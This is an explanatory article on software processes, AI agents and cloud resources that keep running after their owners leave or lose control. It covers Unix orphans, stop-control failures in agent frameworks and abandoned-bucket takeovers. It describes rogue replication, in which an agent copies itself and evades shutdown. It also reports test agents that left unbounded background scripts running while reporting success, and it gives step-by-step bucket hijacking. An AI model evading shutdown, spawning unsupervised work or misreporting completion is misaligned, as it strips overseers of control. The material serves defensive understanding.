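# Autonomous processes that outlive or escape their principals

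## What it means for a process to outlive or escape its principal

An autonomous process outlives its principal when it keeps acting after the person or organisation it acts for has died, left, dissolved or lost interest. It escapes its principal when it acts or copies itself in ways the principal doesn't know about or can't stop. In both cases, software keeps sending messages, spending money or changing records while nobody watches it or takes responsibility for it.

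Processes that outlive or escape their principals are older than AI. A cloud resource is a server, disk, database or similar item that a customer rents over the internet, and it usually runs until somebody switches it off. A botnet is a group of computers that are infected with malicious software and take instructions from a command server, a machine that an attacker controls. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain (a ledger that thousands of independent computers keep in common), and it runs as written whenever someone calls it. AI agents are newer programs that choose their own next steps and can start other programs to help.

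### The terms, and an example

Suppose an analyst at a wholesale company sets up an AI agent to watch suppliers' prices and draft purchase orders. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a large language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat. The analyst's agent starts two sub-agents, one to read suppliers' catalogues and one to check stock. It also sets up a nightly job that compares the day's prices, rents a server in the company's cloud account to run the stock-checking sub-agent, and obtains an access token, a string of characters that an online service accepts in place of a password. Some months later the analyst leaves the company.

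A process is a running program, as distinct from the file that contains it. The agent and its sub-agents are processes. The nightly job is harder to classify, because for most of the day nothing is running and the job is only a line in a schedule. Each night, that line starts a new process with the same permissions as the previous one.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf a process acts and who is meant to answer for it. The analyst is the agent's immediate principal, and the analyst acts for the company. When the analyst leaves, the company remains, so someone may well still be legally responsible, but the only person who knew that the agent existed and what it was for is gone. Google Cloud and other providers use the word more loosely, for anything that can receive access, including a service account, which is an identity that belongs to a program and has no human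 user. A service account cannot answer for anything, so it is not a principal in the sense used here.

The operator is whoever runs a process day to day. The analyst was both operator and principal. If the IT department keeps the rented server patched after the analyst leaves, it becomes the operator of a process it never asked for.

A credential is proof of a right to act. NIST, the US standards agency, lists several technical definitions of *credential* in its glossary. In most of them, a credential binds an identity to something its holder controls, such as a card. An access token is a looser kind of credential. Google Cloud describes its access tokens as bearer tokens, which are not tied to any particular application, so a second program that receives one can use it just as the first did.

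Delegation means handing on a task, usually with some authority to carry it out. The analyst delegated to the agent, which delegated to its sub-agents. A spawn tree is a process together with everything it started, everything those started, and so on. An orphan is a process still running after the program or person that started it has gone. An ownerless process is one that no living person or existing organisation currently answers for. An orphan can still have an owner, as when a colleague takes over the analyst's server and the programs running on it. If nobody takes over, those programs are ownerless in practice, whatever the company's legal position.

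### What a principal supplies

A principal normally provides a process with authority, resources, and accountability together, so people rarely distinguish them. Authority is what the process may do, such as which systems it can enter and which accounts it can draw on. Resources are what keep it running, mainly computing power and the money to pay for it. Accountability means that someone notices when the process goes wrong, corrects it, and bears the consequences if it does harm.

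*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes much the same bundle, in which a human funds the agent's wallet, provides its computing, sets its objective and answers for what follows. The paper is speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard from 2035 for bequeathing agents to heirs, but its account of the present arrangement is not fictional. Much of what a principal supplies is invisible until it ends, a point the paper makes about blockchain agents that also applies well outside blockchains. While the principal is there, someone may notice that the agent has drifted from its purpose and correct it. Once the principal is gone, the drift continues and compounds.

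The three supplies can fail separately because they are held in different places: authority in tokens and permission lists, resources in a billing account, and accountability in a person or an organisation. A process that loses its authority has its requests refused and usually achieves nothing. A process that loses its resources stops, although not always for good. Hu and Fangting point out that an agent on a blockchain freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes if anyone puts money in, even decades later. A process that loses only accountability keeps running as before, with no change visible from the outside. This last case causes most of the difficulty with ownerless processes.

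### Three ways the link breaks

A process can lose its principal when a person dies or changes jobs, or when a company becomes insolvent. Hu and Fangting add the decentralised autonomous organisation, a body that governs itself by its members' votes on a blockchain and can dissolve when they stop participating. They also include the case of an owner who loses the secret key that controls an agent. The owner is alive, may be easy to find and may even accept the blame, but can no longer stop the agent. The blockchain's rules do not distinguish a dead owner's wallet from one whose owner is alive but inactive.

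A process can escape while its principal still exists. In the mild form, which Reid and colleagues place among the ordinary failures of a single organisation, someone terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running unnoticed. In the severe form, rogue replication, an agent copies itself, secures computing power and evades shutdown. Suppose the stock-checking sub-agent opened an account with a different cloud provider and started a copy of itself there. The company would still be solvent, staffed and easy to sue, but it would not know that the copy existed. Reid and colleagues observe that the actions of such copies remain attributable to the organisation that first deployed them, even though no one now oversees them. They also note that rogue replication requires a very capable model, so an organisation can make it less likely by deploying a weaker one.

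Sometimes the principal and the process both still exist, but the record linking them is missing. Reid and colleagues trace this to agents that act through accounts that several people share or that belong to no individual, logs that omit which user a task was for, and identity systems that never linked agents to owners. They regard these as gaps in control that mature technology can close within one organisation. The problem is harder on open networks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. The ratio alone cannot distinguish people who registered agents in bulk from agents whose owners left no trace. People can also conceal the link deliberately. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) groups agents whose owners have died with agents whose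 control someone has hidden behind a decentralised network or an anonymous company, because the search for a responsible party fails in both cases.

A self-sovereign agent, one that pays for and extends its own operation without human involvement, may lack a principal by design. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal obligations into the systems that agents use, distinguishes such an agent from one that has lost its principal. The proposal would deny registration to an agent that acts on its own behalf. If an agent had lost its principal, its authority would lapse along with its credential.

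### What closing the account does

On the analyst's last day, the company closes the analyst's account. How much of the spawn tree stops depends on whose identity each part was using.

The agent itself ran on the analyst's own login, and it stops fairly soon. According to Microsoft, whose Entra ID service handles sign-in for many employers, a user can get no new access tokens once an administrator has disabled the account and revoked the longer-lived tokens that renew access. Existing access tokens work until they expire, by default after an hour. Web applications that issue their own session cookies are less predictable, because Entra ID cannot directly revoke those cookies and an application might not check back with it while its cookie is valid. Microsoft is extending a feature that cuts off access in near real time, but it works only with applications built to support it.

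Whether the access token still works after the analyst leaves depends on its type. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out the rules in its *Admin API* documentation. A personal key stops working when its user leaves the organisation. A service account key continues to work after its creator leaves, until someone archives the service account. A workspace key, which belongs to a shared area of the company's account, also continues to work and may have no expiry date. Anthropic's system records the identity each key acts as in a field called "principal", but this field is empty for a workspace key. If the analyst's key was a workspace key, an administrator who finds it a year later cannot tell from that field whose it was, even if no one made a mistake.

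The nightly job can also keep running after the analyst leaves. GitHub is a site where many companies store code and run automated jobs. Its documentation page *Events that trigger workflows* states that removing a user from an organisation does not stop the scheduled jobs that run in that user's name, provided the account itself is still active. The job stops if the employer manages its staff's GitHub accounts and shuts down the analyst's. If the analyst used a personal account and kept it after leaving, the job continues, and notices about it go to whoever last edited the schedule, who may well be the analyst. GitHub disables scheduled jobs after 60 days without activity in a repository, but only in public repositories, and a wholesaler's purchasing code is unlikely to be public.

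The rented server keeps running because it belongs to the company's cloud project, which also pays for it. It runs under a service account, and service accounts "aren't associated with any particular employee", according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud lists steps that a company may need to take by hand when someone leaves: replacing service account keys, including any copies in source code; regenerating unrestricted API keys; removing the person's login keys from each machine; and looking for programs that the person might have installed as a back door, then rebuilding the machine if in doubt. Some of this happens automatically if the company had already tied machine logins to staff identities. These steps are meant to keep a former employee out, not to find the work that the employee left running. Someone who follows every step may replace the server's keys, confirm that the stock-checking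 program still works with the new ones, and leave it running.

Of the sub-agents, the catalogue reader borrowed the analyst's login and fails when the login does, while the stock checker uses the server's service account and continues. Reid and colleagues argue that a stop signal to a parent agent should propagate to everything below it, but closing an account sends no such signal. The parent agent starts to receive refusals, and the stock checker receives no notice of the change.

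| Part of the tree | Authority after the account closes | Who pays | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and catalogue reader, on the analyst's login | Ends, by default within an hour | Company, until they stop | No one needs to, once they stop |
| Stock checker, on the server's service account | Continues | Company, through its cloud bill | No named person |
| Nightly job, under the analyst's personal GitHub account | Continues | Company | The analyst, who has left |
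| Rented server | Continues | Company, through its cloud bill | A contact in the account's description, if anyone entered one |
| Access token, if it is a workspace key | Continues | Company | No one: the principal field is empty |

### Why it counts as a catastrophic-risk question

None of this makes the analyst's stock checker dangerous, but it is a small instance of a serious problem, because the usual defences against a harmful AI system all depend on its principal. Hu and Fangting list logging, oversight, incident response and liability, and argue that each assumes someone who is still around, is watching and can be found. Logs protect people only if someone reads them. An incident team needs someone who can say what the process is for and has the authority to stop it, and a court needs a defendant. Without the principal, these defences fail together, which is worse than losing any one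 of them because each normally covers gaps in the others.

How much this matters depends on what the process can do and on who else can stop it. Hu and Fangting write of agents with no operator to subpoena and no kill switch. That is almost literally true of software on a public blockchain, but too strong for a rented server, because the cloud provider can turn the machine off if someone gives it a reason to look. A catastrophe would require an agent capable of large-scale harm, authority and money that outlast its principal, and an environment in which no third party can step in, all together. Rogue replication on the open internet would meet all three conditions. Reid and colleagues stress that once the copies had spread, no party could enforce a shutdown across the whole network.

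Most ownerless processes come nowhere near this. They are idle servers, forgotten scripts and reports that nobody opens, and they mainly waste money. This is a judgement, not a count, but it fits how software ages. Passwords expire, services change, and an untended program fails more often than it runs out of control. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization*, for example, warns that automated office routines without a valid owner may break because their connections depended on the departed user's account. It recommends assigning a new co-owner so that the work can continue.

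Because most processes without an owner are harmless, the others are hard to pick out. In Microsoft's system, only users with special privileges can see the flows that have no owner, and the entries look much alike in the list. To find the one that still has a live token and a budget, someone has to know what each flow was for, and in the wholesaler's case the analyst was the person who knew.

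## How delegated work outlives the program that started it

The stock checker in the analyst's spawn tree kept running after the agent above it had failed, because nothing was set up to stop it when that agent failed. On most computer systems, stopping a program does not by default stop what it has started, and programmers have spent some fifty years building exceptions to that rule.

### On a single machine

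Unix, the 1970s operating system whose design Linux and macOS still follow, records the number of each process's parent, the process that started it. When the parent exits, the kernel (the core of the operating system) leaves its children running with the same permissions, open files and network connections. It changes their recorded parent to process 1, the first process to start when the machine boots. On Linux, another long-running process can register to become the new parent of its own descendants instead.

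Process 1 does very little for a process it inherits. When a Unix process finishes, the kernel keeps a small entry holding its result until the parent collects it. Process 1 collects these entries for orphans so that they don't pile up. It has no record of what an orphan was for and never checks whether anyone still wants the work. An administrator who lists the machine's processes a week later can see which user account the orphan runs under, but not the process number of the program that started it.

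Many orphaned processes are deliberate, so Unix can't treat them as errors. Closing a terminal window normally sends a hang-up signal to the programs running in it, and most of them stop. The command *nohup* starts a program that ignores the signal, so that a long computation can continue after its user logs out. Web servers and databases traditionally detach themselves from whatever launched them for the same reason. An administrator who wants to stop a whole family of processes together can put them in a Linux control group, which new descendants join automatically, and then kill everything in the group at once. A control group covers only one machine, however, so any work its members have sent to another computer keeps running.

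### Between machines: Nelson's four treatments

In a remote procedure call, a program on one machine runs a procedure on another and waits for the answer, much as it would for a local procedure. In his doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Remote Procedure Call*, Nelson (1981) defined an orphan as a remote call with an ancestor on a crashed machine. Suppose machine A calls B, B calls C, and C calls D. If B crashes, the calls on C and D are orphans, working towards an answer that B can no longer receive.

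Orphaned work wastes effort, but it can also corrupt results, which is the more serious problem. B may repeat its call after it restarts, and the old and new attempts then run at the same time and can overwrite each other's results. Nelson wanted a guarantee that the old attempt had ended before the new one began. Restarting every machine would provide that guarantee, and his four treatments are meant to provide it while destroying less work.

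Extermination finds orphans and aborts them. Each machine keeps a list of the machines that have called it and a list of those it has called, both on storage that survives a crash. When B restarts, it orders C to abort whatever C was doing for B, and C passes the order on to D. B then notifies A of the crash and resumes normal work. Keeping the lists adds almost no work in normal operation, because they usually change only at the first call between two machines. However, every machine in the chain has to be reachable. If D is also down, or a network fault has cut it off, C cannot confirm that D's part has ended, and B may wait indefinitely. If two machines that have called each other crash together, their orders could also go round in a circle. To prevent this, Nelson's algorithm attaches to each order a list of the recovering machines it has passed through, and a machine already on the list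 does not pass the order on.

Expiration needs no messages. Every remote call carries a time limit, which any further calls inherit, and each machine aborts the calls whose limit has passed. This works even when half the network is unreachable. After a crash, the restarted machine only has to wait until every orphan must be dead. In Nelson's algorithm that takes 2*E* + *S*, where *E* is the expiry interval and *S* is the largest possible disagreement between the machines' clocks. One *E* allows a call made just before the crash to run its full term. The other is needed because each machine checks for expired calls only once per interval. With an interval of five minutes and clocks that agree to within a second, the wait is ten minutes and one second. A shorter interval would reduce the wait but abort slow calls that are still needed. Nelson therefore preferred a long interval, as a fallback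 for when extermination fails. Many later systems let the parent renew the limit, which makes it a lease.

Reincarnation does not need synchronised clocks. When extermination fails, the machine that attempted it declares a new numbered epoch for the network, and every message carries the number of the epoch in which it was sent. A machine that receives a message from a later epoch than its own aborts all the work it is doing for other machines and adopts the new number. This stops the orphans, but it also stops every healthy remote call, and Nelson compared it to a master reset of the whole system. The guarantee is also weaker, because an orphan keeps running until word of the new epoch reaches its machine, although it is certain to be stopped before its parent's new calls start there.

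In gentle reincarnation, a machine entering a new epoch contacts the parent of each call it is serving and kills the call only if the parent fails to respond. Before responding, each parent must check with its own parents, and so on up the chain. A parent that is alive but cut off by a network fault counts as dead, so some wanted work is still killed. Nelson's main objection was the traffic. One failed call among three machines could eventually make thousands or millions of others check on their ancestors, so he ranked reincarnation below expiration.

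He also considered what he called adoption, which leaves orphans alone until the restarted parent repeats its calls and collects them. The parent would have to save its state before every call, which added too much overhead, and an orphan would stay unclaimed if the parent never repeated the call. That would happen to the wholesaler, since the analyst is not coming back. Nelson's treatments also assume that every machine runs the same software and obeys an order to abort. That was reasonable for a research network in 1981, but it doesn't hold for an agent that rents a server from one company and queues a job with another.

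### Tying the child to the parent

Nelson's treatments clean up orphans after a crash. Two later disciplines, supervision trees and structured concurrency, try to prevent them by setting the relation between parent and child when the child starts.

Supervision trees come from Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed in the 1980s for telephone exchanges. Supervisor processes only start, watch and stop the worker processes that do the work. Each worker is linked to its supervisor. If a worker crashes, the supervisor receives a signal and normally starts a replacement. If the supervisor exits, its workers receive a signal and exit too. In an orderly shutdown, a supervisor stops its workers in the reverse of the order in which it started them. It gives each worker time to clean up, five seconds by default, and kills it if it is still running after that.

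The supervision tree covers only the processes that programmers put in it. Erlang also lets a program start a process with no link, and that process survives its parent just as a Unix orphan does. Links also work between machines, but a lost connection triggers them just as a crash does, so a network fault can stop workers whose supervisor is still running. Because supervisors replace workers automatically, someone who kills a troublesome worker by hand will usually see another appear, and has to go through the supervisor to stop it for good.

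Within a single program, structured concurrency applies the stricter rule that a task may not outlive the block of code that started it. Python has supported this since 2022 through task groups. The programmer opens a group and starts tasks in it, and the program cannot move past the end of the block until every task has finished. If one task fails, the group cancels the others and waits for them to end. Anyone who reads the code can see where all the work ends. However, a task that hangs holds up everything after it, and cancellation is only a request that takes effect when the task reaches a point where it can stop.

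Some work should outlast its parent, such as a nightly backup or a payment that settles after the customer has closed the page. Both disciplines allow this if the programmer first decides which longer-lived supervisor or group will hold the work. That decision is a nuisance in a small program, but it is also much of the benefit, because it leaves a record of what holds the work. The analyst's nightly job was legitimate work of this kind, but it kept running after the analyst left because of an accident of account settings, and nobody had chosen who should hold it next. Neither discipline would have been enough to stop it, because neither controls a job that a program has handed to an outside service.

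### Agents that leave work behind

AI agents hand a lot of work to outside services and decide what to start while they are running. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists remote subtasks, queued messages, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials among the things that can outlast an agent's own process.

Sub-agents can outlast their supervisor in the same way. Reid and colleagues call them "unauthorised sub-agent instances" and trace them to gaps in how an organisation tracks its agents' identities and manages their lifecycles. Terminating the supervisor ends only the supervisor's own process. A sub-agent may be a separate process on another machine with its own credentials, in which case it just stops receiving instructions. Reid and colleagues describe this as a mechanism rather than a recorded incident.

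They recommend three controls. The first, which they call recursive shutdown, passes the stop signal down the tree. The second, a limit on each agent's lifespan, stops any that miss the signal. The third is a set of caps on the number of sub-agents, their calls to other services and their use of resources, which contain the damage from any agents that remain. Recursive shutdown is close to Nelson's extermination, and the lifespan limit is close to his expiration, so they share the weaknesses of those methods. For example, a supervisor that crashes sends no signal. Nelson addressed this with a list on storage that survived the crash. An agent system similarly needs a durable record, kept outside the supervisor, of everything the supervisor has started.

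Recursive shutdown for AI agents dates back at least to 2023, when *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI paper by Shavit and colleagues, proposed that the original user should be able to stop every sub-agent gracefully. The paper left open how a company could make sure that agents start only sub-agents that can be stopped. Graceful stopping is also difficult in itself. In the paper's example, an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has sent two invitations when someone turns it off. The paper suggests that the agent launch a script in advance to warn the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. The script has to keep running after the agent stops, so a well-designed shutdown may depend on an orphaned process.

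An agent can also leave work behind without using sub-agents, as happened in a February 2026 laboratory test described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, using the models Claude Opus and Kimi K2.5. The agents ran around the clock on isolated virtual machines. They had email, chat accounts and persistent memory, and could run any command. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

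In one case study, someone who was not the agents' owner tried to draw them into endless loops. When asked to watch its files until nothing changed, an agent called Ash waited about three minutes and stopped properly. The person then asked Ash to write the time into a file and monitor that file for staleness. Ash started one background script to update the file and another to watch it, gave neither a stopping condition, and reported that the set-up was complete. When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed the difficulty of killing the scripts later as one of the problems. It then offered to build a more scalable version and left the existing scripts running. In a later attempt, Ash and a second agent, Flux, had instructions to answer each other's messages. They did so for about an hour before ending their relay jobs. Flux also created a scheduled job to check for Ash's messages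 indefinitely.

The person who asked for the scripts had no authority over the server they ran on, and the owner, who did, had not asked for them. The scripts therefore lacked an informed principal from the moment they started. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how often they occur, and their set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent. They also found that agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner directed them to. But the loops came from ordinary-sounding requests, and in each case the agent reported success and moved on.

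### How well agent frameworks stop their own work

Agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, include controls for stopping work. A developer can cancel a run, set a time limit, or add an approval gate, which pauses the run before a sensitive action until a person approves or rejects it. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether these controls do what their names imply in six open-source frameworks.

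The core tests use no AI model because they examine how the framework behaves regardless of the model's output. Khan built the smallest workflow that could show each failure, with a tool that wrote to a log at the moment its action took effect, and decided in advance what would count as a violation. In a cancellation orphan, the action takes effect after the caller sees that the run is cancelled. In a timeout zombie, the action takes effect after the framework reports that time has run out. (A Unix zombie, by contrast, is a process that has finished but still has an entry in the process table.) In a sibling leak, an approval gate pauses its own branch of the work, but another branch in the same step acts before the person has decided. Each test gave the same verdict in at least three separate computing environments.

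| Framework | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout | Sibling acts during an approval pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No; refuses a time limit on a tool it cannot interrupt | Yes |
| CrewAI | Yes | Action takes effect, and only then does the timeout appear | Not comparable: people review only after the action |
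| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All six frameworks produced cancellation orphans under some conditions. In the five Python frameworks, the orphans appeared when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution that the framework could not interrupt. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tried them. LangGraph.js, which runs on JavaScript, produced orphans even without a worker thread. A developer who cancels a run may not know which kind of tool is running. The timeout results vary more, partly because LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a whole run, so Khan had to impose one from outside. The OpenAI kit's refusal shows that a framework can avoid the problem by rejecting requests it cannot carry out.

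The sibling leak appeared in all five frameworks that have an approval gate before the action, and Khan ranks it as the most serious of the three failures because a rejection comes too late to stop the action. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate ran during the pause, while none of the 694 actions that came after the gate or in a later step did.

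Whether this happens in real use depends on how often a model proposes a sensitive action alongside another action. Khan ran each of four models 300 times across three tasks chosen because they tend to provoke this pattern. An action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened every time a model proposed the pattern. On τ-bench, an independent set of customer-service tasks, models mostly took sensitive actions one at a time, and none of the 71 batches that contained one paired it with a harmless lookup. But on tasks that called for two sensitive actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o sent both together in all 500 runs. Newer models may well behave differently, but the frameworks would still let the second action through.

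Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports of failed stop controls. Six concerned work that ran again when a paused run resumed, five concerned parallel approvals, and two concerned cancellation. In one of those two, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its user cancelled the run. No report described a sibling action that took effect while someone was deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes only from the experiments.

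Better engineering solves part of the problem. Temporal, a system that records each step of a job so the job can resume after a crash, did not repeat completed work in Khan's tests. It still produced a cancellation orphan when the task sent no heartbeats, because Temporal delivers cancellations only to tasks that send heartbeats. When the same task sent heartbeats, it stopped before acting.

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through before it takes effect. With it in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked. The guarantee holds only if no action can bypass the gate. Below the application level, SoundGate protects network traffic, but Ash's two scripts worked on a local file, so it would have missed them unless someone had also routed the agent's shell commands through it.

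The orphans in Khan's tests are brief because a cancelled tool finishes only the action under way and then ends. That is serious if the action is a payment but trivial if it is a search. Ash's scripts had no set end, and a framework's cancel button could not have stopped them, because by the time anyone might have pressed it they were ordinary background processes on the owner's server.

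## Cloud resources and company agents whose owners have left

Switching off the server would have ended Ash's background scripts. In a company's cloud account, the server itself may be forgotten. An employee with the right permissions can create one with a single command, and the provider bills the company from then on. Deciding when to delete it is usually nobody's job. Projects end, people change teams or leave, and a colleague who finds the server later can see that it is running but not whether anything depends on it. Anyone who deletes it risks breaking a system and being blamed, whereas the company pays the bill if they leave it running.

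### Counting idle machines

Researchers have counted idle servers rather than ownerless ones, because a server without an owner looks much like any other from outside. Koomey and Taylor (2015), in *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are 'Comatose'*, used records from nearly 4,000 servers in North American companies. They called a server comatose if it had delivered no information or computing service for at least six months, and they excluded new servers awaiting use. Thirty per cent were comatose. They applied that percentage to a 2012 count of 35 million servers to estimate that 10 million were comatose worldwide. The worldwide estimate is much less reliable than the sample result, because all the records came from customers of TSO Logic, which sold software for finding waste in data centres.

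*Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux* (Koomey and Taylor, 2017) repeated the exercise with data from 2015. The new sample had more than 16,000 physical servers and 32,000 virtual machines, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. (A virtual machine is a software imitation of a computer, and many can share one physical server.) In companies that had taken no action, about 25% of the physical servers and about 30% of the virtual machines were comatose. Virtual machines are closer to what a cloud customer rents, although these ran in companies' own data centres.

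At the facilities that stayed in the study for both years, the share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% after managers saw the first results. Staff could evidently work out which servers were safe to switch off once they had a list and a reason to act. Koomey and Taylor warn against drawing precise conclusions until larger samples exist. They also give the number of quarter-hour readings in the six months as 5,760, although that many readings would cover only 60 days.

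An idle server may still have an owner who is keeping it as a spare. A survey of this kind would also miss the wholesaler's ownerless server, because the stock checker on it works every day and the survey would class the server as active.

Newer figures are broader but less exact. The software company Flexera surveyed 753 cloud decision-makers and users for its 2026 report, and they estimated that 29% of their spending on cloud infrastructure and platforms was wasted, according to TechInformed. *AI drives wasted cloud spend higher despite FinOps gains* (Williams, 2026) reports that this was the first increase in five years. The estimate includes any spending that respondents thought avoidable, such as on a busy but oversized server, so it does not show how much was spent on forgotten machines.

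An idle machine does harm mainly by wasting money and electricity. Participants in a 2012 industry drive switched off about 20,000 comatose servers, saving about 5 megawatts of computing load and another 4 of cooling and other overheads. Koomey and Taylor consider security the stronger reason to act, because a server that nobody uses is unlikely to have the latest patches and gives an intruder a way into the data centre.

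### When the name outlives the resource

Deleting a forgotten resource stops the bill, but it can create a more serious problem if other programs still refer to the resource by name. Suppose the analyst had put a small script in a bucket (a named container for files in Amazon's S3 storage service) and set the stock checker to download and run that script every night. A year later, someone in the IT department finds a bucket holding one file that nobody recognises, and deletes the bucket. A stranger can then take over the stock checker as follows.

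1. The stock checker keeps requesting the script, and Amazon's servers reply that the bucket does not exist. Anyone else who tries the name gets the same reply, so a stranger who finds the name in old documentation can tell that it is free.
2. The stranger creates a bucket with that name in their own account. AWS's *Namespaces for general purpose buckets*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, confirms that anyone can reuse a deleted name from the shared pool and may then receive requests meant for the old bucket.
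3. The stranger turns on logging, learns from the requests which file the stock checker wants, and uploads a malicious file under the same filename.
4. The following night, the stock checker downloads the stranger's file and runs it on the wholesaler's server, with all the permissions of the server's service account.

The stock checker relies on a name that now belongs to the stranger, who didn't have to guess a password or break into anything. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the stock checker really is talking to Amazon and the certificate is genuine.

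The same thing happens with websites. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the internet's directory of names, and an organisation can add an entry that points one of its own names to a site at a cloud provider. If it deletes the site but forgets the entry, the entry becomes a dangling record. *Hazy Hawk*, a profile by the network security company Infoblox, describes a criminal group that looks for dangling records and registers the abandoned cloud names they point to. The group's pages then appear under the domains of organisations such as Deloitte, Berkeley and UNICEF, and send visitors to technical support scams, fake antivirus pages and malware. Infoblox first noticed the group through strange search results for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The results led to a subdomain apparently set up to test an application on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The subdomain's DNS entry still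 pointed to an Azure site name that the group now held.

### What 150 abandoned buckets received

In November 2024, the security company watchTowr began registering abandoned bucket names to see who was still using them. Its researchers searched the web, public code and documentation for references to deleted buckets that had probably belonged to governments, large companies, security vendors or major open-source projects. They registered promising names through Amazon's ordinary form and logged the incoming requests. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in 2025, reports that about 150 buckets received more than 8 million requests in two months. The experiment cost a little over $400, including the charges for searching the logs.

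The requests came from government networks in the United States (including NASA's), the United Kingdom, Australia, South Korea and several other countries. Others came from military networks, banks, universities, Fortune 500 companies, a major payment card network and cybersecurity firms. watchTowr identified the requesters by their internet addresses, which can show whose network a request came from but usually not which machine or person sent it. One machine can also send thousands of requests. watchTowr supplied no malicious files, so nobody knows how many of the requesting machines would have run one. That would have depended on what each machine requested and whether it checked what it received.

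| What machines requested | What a hostile holder of the bucket could have done | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Updates for a Linux antivirus program | Offer a false update | The update tools check a cryptographic signature and would have refused it |
| Update notices for Mac applications | Show a false notice telling the user to download a new copy by hand | The updater rejects packages from another developer, but does not check the notice |
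| Templates for setting up cloud systems | Give outsiders access to the customer's cloud account | No check that watchTowr reports |
| Settings for VPN appliances, which control remote access to a company's network | Take control of the appliance | No check that watchTowr reports |
| Lists of components for building software | Insert malicious code into programs that other people then install | A signature check that is possible but, in watchTowr's view, very rare |

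In the antivirus case, the protection came from a signature, which shows who published a file wherever it is stored. Without a signature, a machine can judge the file's source only by the bucket's name.

Emscripten, an open-source project, had removed one bucket from its documentation in March 2015, but machines were still requesting installers from it more than nine years later. Another bucket had served Houseparty, a social network that shut down in 2021. Copies of the Houseparty app at almost 3,000 internet addresses were still checking that bucket for updates, although nobody controlled it. watchTowr also saw employees of one VPN vendor try to set up systems from a template in a bucket that their own company had apparently abandoned.

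watchTowr sells a service that finds exposures like these, and it looked for names that would make an impression, so its 150 buckets do not indicate how dangerous a typical abandoned bucket is. They do show that a dangerous one is cheap to find.

watchTowr also had difficulty disposing of the buckets. It could not release names it was about to write about or look after them forever. It returned a few to vendors it already knew, and Amazon took over almost all the rest and withdrew the names from use. Returning every bucket to its original owner would have meant finding the right person in organisations of perhaps 20,000 people and confirming that they were entitled to it. The organisations still existed, but in many cases no one there could easily have shown that the bucket was theirs.

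### Reused addresses, and what attackers choose

A server also has an IP address, the number that other machines use to reach it. The older type, IPv4, is scarce, so cloud providers reassign each address soon after a customer gives it up. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds* (2022), Eric Pauley and colleagues tested how much a stranger could collect just by renting servers and listening. Over 101 days from March 2021, they started more than 3 million servers in one Amazon region and received 1.5 million different addresses, 56% of the estimated pool. More than 5 million messages arrived from other cloud services, many containing financial transactions, locations or personal details. The researchers also identified 5,446 domain names that an attacker could have exploited this way, including 23 of the 1,000 most popular.

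*Cloud Squatting*, Pauley's plain-language account of the same work, describes a financial company that was sending transaction data to addresses it no longer controlled, and phones that were sending data to analytics services that had closed. Pauley and colleagues did not know whether any attacker was collecting such data.

Two years later, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) found evidence of real takeovers, though of a different kind, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*. They monitored domain names that pointed to cloud resources and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites. They started with 1.5 million names in January 2020 and had 3.1 million three years later. They took regular snapshots of each site, looked for groups of sites that changed in similar ways at about the same time, and checked the new content by hand. They then used these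 cases to build signatures for finding others. They identified 20,904 hijacks, which affected 31% of the Fortune 500. A third lasted more than 65 days.

None of the hijacks that Frieß and colleagues found involved an IP address. Attackers chose resources whose names they could type in, as watchTowr did, because getting a particular IP address means drawing repeatedly from a large random pool. They also preferred domains with a good reputation, because 75% of the abuse was search spam, which uses a trusted domain's standing to push pages up the search rankings. But Frieß and colleagues identified hijacks by the malicious content on the site, so their method would probably miss someone who acquired an old address and silently recorded its traffic. Pauley's question therefore remains open.

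Amazon planned countermeasures in response to the 2022 study, and providers began to warn customers about leftover references. One proposed defence marks each released address with the account that last held it and offers it back to that account first. Pauley, Domico and colleagues point out in *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (2022) that an attacker can defeat this by opening many accounts. They propose that customers who take addresses and quickly release them, as scanners do, should keep getting the same few addresses. In simulations, this reduced attackers' success by 83.8% compared with providers' existing policies. Pauley and colleagues note that the earlier measurement had cost only $2,089.76, so price alone would not have deterred anyone from repeating it.

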